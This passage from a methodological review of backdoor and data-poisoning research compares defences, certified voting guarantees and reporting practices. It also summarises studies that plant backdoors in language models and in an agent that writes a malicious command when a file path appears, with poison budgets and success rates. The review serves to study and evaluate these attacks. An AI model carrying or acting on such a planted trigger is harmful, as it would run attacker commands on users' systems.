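A defence can also appear to improve a model that only needed more training. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, the training settings schedule the first drop in the learning rate for the end of training, so it never takes effect. The resulting models are less accurate than they could be, and defences that include fine-tuning give them some of the training they missed. Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for one of these attacks, WaNet. Three such defences raised the control models' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points before the correction, but lowered it by 0.78 points afterwards. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two made claims of no accuracy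 loss that depended on the undertrained models.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes, as it can after an attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired a backdoored model trained on CIFAR-100. The repair left an ASR of 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large, even for the worst of 100 classes. The backdoor came from Input-Aware, another of the three attacks with the faulty schedule. If Song and colleagues used that schedule, the overall gain may also come from extra training.

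### Does the model give the right answer again?

A lower ASR shows that the model gives the attacker's answer less often, but its new answers may also be wrong. BackdoorBench therefore includes robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = triggered inputs given their true label ÷ all triggered inputs

Suppose an evaluator tests a traffic-sign detector on 1,000 stop signs with a sticker that should make it see a speed limit.

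| | "Speed limit" | "Stop" | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 950 | 30 | 20 |
| After the defence | 50 | 400 | 550 |

The defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 5%, but robust accuracy rises only from 3% to 40%. The detector still misreads 600 of the 1,000 stop signs. The defence nearly stops an attacker who needs the signs to be read as speed limits, but an attacker who would accept any wrong answer still succeeds 60% of the time.

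ASR and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 100%, because the attacker's label is wrong for every input in the test. Wu and colleagues use the gap between this sum and 100% to measure how well a defence restores the right answers. In the example, the gap is 55 points. Wu and colleagues found the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), followed by the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They suggest that the right answer is harder to recover when there are more classes to choose from.

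Ordinary mistakes probably explain part of the pattern. One of their clean networks classifies 93.65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet images. Even if a defence removed every effect of the backdoor, the gap on Tiny ImageNet would still be about 42 points. Robust accuracy is therefore easier to interpret when compared with a clean model's accuracy on the same triggered inputs. This comparison also accounts for triggers that make an image harder to recognise.

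The name for this quantity varies between studies. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls it "poisoned accuracy". Some defences refuse to answer when they detect a trigger. These refusals should be counted separately, because they stop the attack but don't give the user an answer. Refusals on clean inputs count against ordinary performance.

BackdoorBench also combines the changes in ASR and clean accuracy into a single rating. This rating has the usual weakness of combined scores, which is that a large gain on one measure can offset a large loss on the other. A defence that lowered ASR from 100% to 0% and clean accuracy from 93% to 10% would score 0.585, while doing nothing scores 0.5.

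### Several attacks on one dataset

Most studies test a defence against one attack at a time, but several people could poison the same web dataset. Alex and colleagues planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB, each with a different trigger and target class. No image had more than one trigger, and the poisoned images made up about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB. The defender controlled training and had 250 images known to be clean.

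They measured clean accuracy on the ordinary test set and a separate ASR for each trigger, leaving out images from its target class. The table gives results for three defences, including their own, BaDLoss:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Mean ASR | Highest ASR | GTSRB accuracy | Mean ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 81.1% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 89.2% | 100% |
| Frequency analysis | 9.8% | 28.5% | 66.7% | 97.4% | 73.9% | 100% |
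| Spectral signatures | 90.8% | 46.4% | 99.8% | 96.6% | 80.8% | 100% |
| BaDLoss | 88.4% | 8.0% | 33.5% | 94.8% | 10.3% | 49.3% |

A defence can lower the mean ASR and still leave some backdoors working almost every time. Spectral signatures roughly halved the mean on CIFAR-10, but three of the seven triggers still worked more than 90% of the time.

Testing the attacks one at a time would have given different results. With spectral signatures as the defence, one faint pattern on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 1.9% when it was the only attack, but 99.8% when all seven were present. One attack can also make another more effective. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger had an ASR of 1.0% alone and 93.1% alongside the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suspect that another trigger in the same corner trained the network to rely on that part of the image.

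BaDLoss records how the model's error on each training image changes during a trial run. It then removes the 40% of images whose error changes least like that of known clean images, and the defender trains a new model on the rest. Since only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, at least four-fifths of the removed images were clean. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on GTSRB. When CIFAR-10 contained only one attack, accuracy fell by an average of 6.8 points.

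On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss had a much lower mean attack success rate than spectral signatures, but its accuracy was 2.4 points lower, so neither defence was better on both measures. BaDLoss also removed more images than spectral signatures, which removed 15%. Running both filters at several removal rates would show how much of BaDLoss's lower attack success rate comes from choosing images better and how much from removing more of them.

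The paper's abstract gives an average ASR of 64.48% for the other defences on CIFAR-10, but that average includes the model with no defence. The six defences alone average 61.7%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### The same defence on larger datasets

In a 2025 study, Abad and colleagues ran about 3,000 experiments to test 15 defences against five attacks, using four network designs and three datasets. They reported clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), and included runs without poison. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only Metasift, which acts before training, did well on both measures. It kept average ASR at or below 1% and accuracy between about 66% and 80%. The other defences left ASR high or reduced accuracy to almost nothing.

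Metasift did far worse on the smaller CIFAR-100, where its average accuracy was 12.6% even when the training data contained no poison. Another defence, AIBD, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.1% at a poison rate of 1%, but an accuracy of only 2.9%. A defence that works on one dataset may not work on another, even one that looks easier.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence at its default settings, which treats them alike but gives only one point on each defence's curve. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defences. A defence that destroyed accuracy on ImageNet-1K might have been usable at a weaker setting. In ten repetitions of one CIFAR-100 experiment, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of them. Each point on a curve should therefore come from several training runs.

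### Guarantees from a vote

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows only that a defence works against the attacks tested. Only about 58% of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular answer.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a proof by training many separate models:

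1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of *k* groups. The rule depends only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example doesn't move any others.
2. The developer trains one model on each group.
3. For each new input, the models vote, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Inserting or deleting one example affects one group, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to its closest rival, which reduces the winner's lead by two. The number of changes that can't alter the answer is therefore

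*ρ* = (winner's votes − rival's votes − *t*) ÷ 2, rounded down

where *t* is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. The calculation uses whichever rival gives the smallest result.

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 6 for "deer". "Cat" wins ties with "dog" because it has a lower class number, so *ρ* = (30 − 14 − 0) ÷ 2 = 8. Eight changes could at worst produce a tie of 22 to 22, which "cat" would still win. A ninth could make it 21 to 23. If "dog" won ties, the guarantee would cover only seven changes.

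Editing an existing example counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting one example and inserting another, possibly in a different group. Eight changes therefore cover eight insertions or four edits.

The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses those changes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It requires training to be fully repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may already be wrong. They therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and whose answers are guaranteed to stay the same under a given number of changes.

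A guarantee for an unmodified photograph doesn't cover the same photograph with a trigger added at test time. The evaluator can recount the votes on the triggered image, but a large enough lead only proves that poisoning within the budget didn't change the answer to that image. The trigger could still fool models trained on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore extends the protection to backdoors only on the assumption that the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. The poetry-style trigger described earlier often worked on a clean model, which violates that assumption.

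The price is accuracy, because each model sees only a small part of the data. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi report:

| Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None: under half are correct |

Undefended networks in the studies above score about 92% to 94% on CIFAR-10. The vote with 50 groups scores more than 20 points lower, though part of the difference may come from the network design. By the measures in the table, 50 groups are better than 250 on both accuracy and protection. But the guarantee can't exceed half the number of groups, so 50 groups can't protect any image against more than 25 changes, while 250 groups could in principle protect some against up to 125. Plotting certified accuracy against the number of changes would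 show where the larger number of groups becomes useful.

Many real attacks also make many more than nine changes. An attacker who edits 1% of CIFAR-10's training images makes 1,000 changes, far beyond any guarantee possible with 50 groups. The vote may still stop such an attack, but an evaluator would have to measure the attack's ASR in the usual way.

Protection reduces ordinary accuracy much less when the attacker is restricted in what they can change. Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can change only labels. Every model can learn from all the images without their labels, but uses only its own group's labels. With 1,000 groups, this version was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10, and half the test images were classified correctly and protected against 392 changed labels.

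The vote also takes more computing power when the model is in use. Wang and Feizi reduced the extra computation by making each model smaller as they added groups. On a version of ImageNet with small images, training 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. But the 16 models took 119 seconds to classify the 50,000 validation images, compared with 15 seconds for the large model.

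*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training example in several models. Such changes may help only to a limited extent. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting defences that use the most data-efficient learning method are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, if the paper's conjecture is correct. In that case, large improvements would have to come mainly from models that learn more from less data.

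## What would a comparable record of a poisoning study contain?

A reader comparing two poisoning studies usually has to collect details from the main text, captions and appendices, and some details may be missing. If every study included the same short record, readers could see at once whether two results are comparable. The record proposed below has nine fields and is not an accepted standard.

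| Field | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The inputs and outcome the attacker wants, and which inputs count as everything else | Choosing the target to suit the results |
| Write access | Which items the attacker can reach, what changes are possible, and at which stage | Treating two attackers as equals because their poison rates match |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model, the data and the training | Expecting an attack to work on a model the attacker has never seen |
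| Budget | Count, rate, tokens and exposures, plus the share of the targeted class or task | Ranking attacks by whichever unit suits one of them |
| Control model | How it was trained, and on what | Blaming the poison for the effects of ordinary training |
| Ordinary performance | Scores for both models, with margins of error | Mistaking a test that is too small for evidence of no harm |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | The event, the number of test cases, the attempts per case, and the control model's rate | Comparing different events, or counting a clean model's mistakes as successes |
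| Spillover or false firing | The rate outside the target, and the number of tests | Calling an attack precise without checking |
| Repetition | The number of independent targets and training runs | Treating many results from one model as independent evidence |

The budget field includes the share of the targeted class because an attacker who can't change labels can often poison only that class. *Checkerboard* (2026), a study of backdoors that leave labels unchanged, gives both shares. In CIFAR-10, its 20 poisoned images are 0.04% of the dataset and 0.4% of the target class. In CIFAR-100, its 50 poisoned images are 0.1% of the dataset but 10% of the target class, which has only 500 images. An attacker limited to one such class could never poison more than 1% of the dataset.

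### What existing schemes leave out

Several schemes already describe attacks in a standard form. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts papers by lifecycle stage, security objective, attacker capability, attack mechanism and defence layer. The two researchers checked their scheme against NIST's taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and a list of risks from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit. Recording the stage is useful because, as they point out, "poisoning" can mean tampering with pretraining data, a chatbot's documents or an agent's memory.

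Their scheme has no field for the amount of poison, the event that counts as success, the number of attempts or the control model. The 250-document backdoor and the agent backdoor would therefore fall under the same stage and capability, although one uses about 2,000 times as many poisoned documents as the other. NIST's list of capabilities also leaves out the amount of poison. These omissions are reasonable in schemes meant to classify attacks, but because of them, two studies in the same category may not be comparable.

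Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model on safety, privacy and utility. This is a sensible check before release, but the model that learned to promote a made-up textbook would have passed the utility comparison easily, because ordinary training had raised its scores.

Some researchers have made their own forms. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared four attack papers in a table with columns for image processing, the optimiser, the kind of training, the attacker's knowledge and the limit on pixel changes, but none for the number of poisoned images, the number of trials or ordinary accuracy. Sun and colleagues describe each experiment in a configuration file. Their printed example lists the model, the training method, the number of passes, the number of poisoned examples and what those examples contain, which is enough to calculate exposures.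 It has no entry for the random seed or the control model, but adding them would take two lines.

### Four studies in one table

The table fills in the record for four results. For the image benchmark, it uses *Witches' Brew*, the most successful attack in the from-scratch CIFAR-10 test. "Not reported" means the information is in neither the paper nor its appendices.

| Field | Schwarzschild and colleagues: CIFAR-10 from scratch | Souly and colleagues: 13B model, 250 documents | Sun and colleagues: Qwen-3-8B, years in poems | Hu and colleagues: 4B agent, file path |
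|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One test image gets the attacker's label | Gibberish after a trigger | Any year from 1970 to 2025 in a poem | A malicious command when the request contains the path |
| Everything else | All other images | Text without the trigger | All other tasks | Requests without the path |
| Write access | Alter assigned images of one class, labels fixed, before training | Insert documents before pretraining | Insert examples before fine-tuning | Insert documents before pretraining |
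| Knowledge | Parameters of one ResNet-18 | Not reported | Can't see system prompts; otherwise not reported | Nothing about the model, clean data mixture or training settings |
| Poison count | 500 | 250 | 10 | Not reported; about 500,000 implied |
| Poison rate | 1% of images | 0.00016% of tokens | 1% of examples, 1.8% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
| Poisoned tokens | Not applicable | 420,000 | About 3,000 | About 100 million |
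| Exposures | 100,000 | 250 | 60 | About 500,000 |
| Control model | Clean ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, but no VGG11 | No clean 13B model | The original model | One clean 4B model |
| Ordinary performance | Not reported after poisoning | Not reported | Not reported for this version | 67.2% of commands start correctly; control 64.6% |
| Success | 26% of 300 trained models | Average perplexity rise above 200 on 300 passages | 91.5% of 500 prompts | 92.7% of 995 requests |
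| Attempts per case | 1 | Not reported | 1, averaged over three rounds | 32, at least one must succeed |
| Control model's rate | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |
| Spillover or false firing | Not reported | Not reported | Plotted, but no number given | 0% on 300 ordinary requests |
| Repetition | 100 targets, each on 3 networks | 3 training runs | 1 training run | 3 poisoned runs, 1 clean run |

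Some gaps are easy to fill from other information. Hu and colleagues list the number of documents at their main poison rate only as "full", but a tenth of that rate was 50,000 documents, so the full set should be about 500,000. Their method of writing the documents gives the same total, since they combined 20 domains, 500 topics per domain and 50 writing styles.

The missing control for the 13B model matters more for measuring ordinary performance than for measuring the attack. The attack failed when Souly and colleagues used only 100 documents, so the trigger alone can't explain the result with 250. But they ran standard benchmarks only on other models, so the paper doesn't show whether the poison made the 13B model worse at ordinary tasks.

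The agent had no false firings in 300 ordinary requests, which shows that it doesn't write the command at random. But the trigger was any file path that included the name of the company providing the model, and these requests don't show whether a path with another company's name would also set it off. Hu and colleagues tested a harmless substitute only for their other trigger, the rare string. If paths in general set off the backdoor, it would affect far more users than the attacker intended and would be easier to discover.

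### 250 documents or 2,500?

Inserting 250 documents was enough to backdoor a 13B model, while 2,500 barely worked on a 4B agent, but these results don't show that agents need at least ten times as much poison. Both attackers had similar write access to pretraining data, and their token budgets were almost equal despite the tenfold difference in documents. However, they wanted different behaviours, and only the agent went through further training before the test. Success was also measured differently, with one result reported as an average rise in perplexity over three training runs and the other as the share of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts, from a single run.

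The comparison also mixes two backdoors from the same study. The 4B agent's 1.4% success rate with 2,500 poisoned documents comes from the rare-string trigger. Hu and colleagues tested the much more effective file-path trigger on the 4B agent with only two amounts of poison, 250 documents and the full set of about 500,000. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded on 995 requests in one run. With the full set, it succeeded 92.7% of the time. The number of documents this backdoor needs could therefore be anywhere between the two, a 2,000-fold range.

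The evidence doesn't support the claim that agents need ten times as much poison, or any other ratio. A defender still shouldn't assume that 250 documents are enough to plant every behaviour, because that many failed to plant this command in a 4B agent. The failure at 2,500 documents shouldn't reassure a defender either, since nobody tested the more dangerous trigger with that many documents on the 4B model.

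### 91.5% or 92.7%?

The headline ASRs of the poem attack and the agent backdoor differ by only 1.2 points, which would not show that either attack works better even if the two studies had measured the same thing. The choice of 500 prompts alone gives the 91.5% a margin of error of about 2.4 points, and the agent's three training runs ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with only one seed, but when they repeated the experiment on three other models, results typically varied by about five points between seeds.

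The number of attempts makes a much larger difference. The 91.5% is the chance that a single poem mentions a year, while the 92.7% is the chance that at least one of the agent's 32 attempts produces the attacker's outcome. The agent's single-attempt rate is 50.9%, so the attacker's outcome appeared far more often per attempt in the poems. The poem attack's rate over 32 attempts would be at least 91.5% and probably higher, but the paper doesn't report it.

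The events counted as successes are also very different. A poem counts if it mentions any of 56 years, while the agent must write one particular command. Across all 12 models, Sun and colleagues found an average ASR of 77.9% when any year counted and the poisoned examples named a year five times. When the attacker wanted only 1997, the average was 64.5%. The poisoned examples for the first version contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average. *Localize-and-Detect* accepts only words from the poisoned examples. Under that stricter rule, many of those poems wouldn't count, and the ASR would probably be much lower.

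Reporting only the best result can also overstate an attack's success. The 91.5% is the highest of 192 results, one for each combination of 12 models and 16 versions of the attack. The highest of many noisy results tends to be partly due to luck, so a repeat would probably score somewhat lower. The agent result is also the best of several, but averaging three runs reduces the role of luck. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* avoids the problem by studying different attack settings on a separate validation set and keeping the test set for the final measurement. A record should state whether the researchers picked the reported version after seeing its test score.

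The results show that both attacks work most of the time by their own definitions, but they don't support ranking one above the other. Even the large difference in single-attempt rates reflects only how often each outcome occurs, and an unwanted year in a poem is a much smaller problem than a command that lets an attacker run programs on someone's computer.

### The same 1%

At a poison rate of 1%, *Witches' Brew* succeeded 26% of the time on the image benchmark, while the poem attack succeeded 91.5% of the time. This difference alone doesn't show that language models are more vulnerable than image classifiers.

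The two budgets have the same poisoning rate but differ in almost every other way. The 500 altered images come from one class of 5,000, so they are 10% of that class, and the other 4,500 images are clean and can counteract them. The 10 poisoned poems are the only poems in the training set, so they are 100% of the targeted task, with no clean poems to counteract them. The image attacker could change each pixel only slightly and couldn't change the labels, while the poem attacker wrote the entire response. However, the poisoned images had far more exposures, 100,000 compared with 60 for the poems.

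Write access is also easier to judge for the images, because Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated how much of a class one source might control. They searched Google Images for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs), and only dogs had a source with more than 10. An attacker who controlled a single website would therefore rarely reach the 10% that the benchmark allows. Sun and colleagues give no similar estimate of how easily someone could get 10 poems into a fine-tuning dataset.

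The results don't show which of the two kinds of model is more vulnerable. But the image result is fairly well supported, even though the paper doesn't report how often clean networks give the attacker's label. The average combines success rates of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Clean versions of the first two networks misclassify only 5.0% and 6.6% of test images, and only some of those mistakes would match the label the attacker wants, so accidental errors can't explain success rates of 45% or 25%.

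The 8% on VGG11 is less certain because the paper gives no clean accuracy for that network on the full dataset. Three other attacks that also used no trigger can serve as a rough control. They succeeded in only 5 of 300 trials on VGG11, or 1.7%. Unless those attacks made accidental successes rarer, a clean network would probably score no higher, and eight successes in 100 would be unlikely to come from chance alone.

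### The smallest useful record

Most fields in a full record describe choices that the researchers have already made, so filling them in takes a few minutes. Only the control model and the repeated runs need much extra computing, which may be a burden when each training run takes days.

Training clean controls adds little compute to a fine-tuning study. Sun and colleagues needed about half an hour on one graphics processor for each LoRA run, or about 275 hours for roughly 550 runs. One clean control for each of their 12 models would have added about six hours, or 2%. Pretraining takes far more compute. Hu and colleagues used 16 processors for four and a half days to pretrain each 4B model, which is more than 1,700 processor-hours. But their 12 poisoned 4B models at the main poison rate could share one clean control, so the control added only about 8% to the compute used to pretrain them.

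If space or money is short, six items are enough to expose the problems in all three comparisons:

- The exact event that counts as success, and the inputs on which the researchers looked for it.
- What the attacker could change, and at which stage of training.
- The amount of poisoned and clean data, in items and in tokens where there are any, with the number of passes and the poisoned share of the targeted class or task.
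- Ordinary performance and ASR for both the poisoned model and the control, each with the number of test cases.
- The number of attempts at each test case, and whether one success is enough.
- The number of independent targets and training runs.

This leaves out the attacker's knowledge and any separate test for spillover. Both are still worth reporting, and they are essential in a study that claims its attack is hard to notice or works on unfamiliar models. The six items can fit in a table and its caption. Khan and Abusaqer already give a row for each dataset, poison rate and model, with accuracy, the drop in accuracy and the ASR. In one row, a support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, loses 3.3 points of accuracy at a poison rate of 20% and has an ASR above 99%. Another column could hold the clean model's ASR, which they could measure by giving the triggered images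 to models they had already trained.

Training a clean control may still take too much computation for the largest models. Training a 13B model on 260 billion tokens takes roughly eight times as much as one of the 4B runs. In that case, a model trained with too little poison to plant the backdoor is a reasonable substitute. Souly and colleagues already have three such 13B models, each trained with 100 poisoned documents. Running the same benchmarks on those and on the three models trained with 250 poisoned documents would give a first estimate of the damage to ordinary task performance without any new training.
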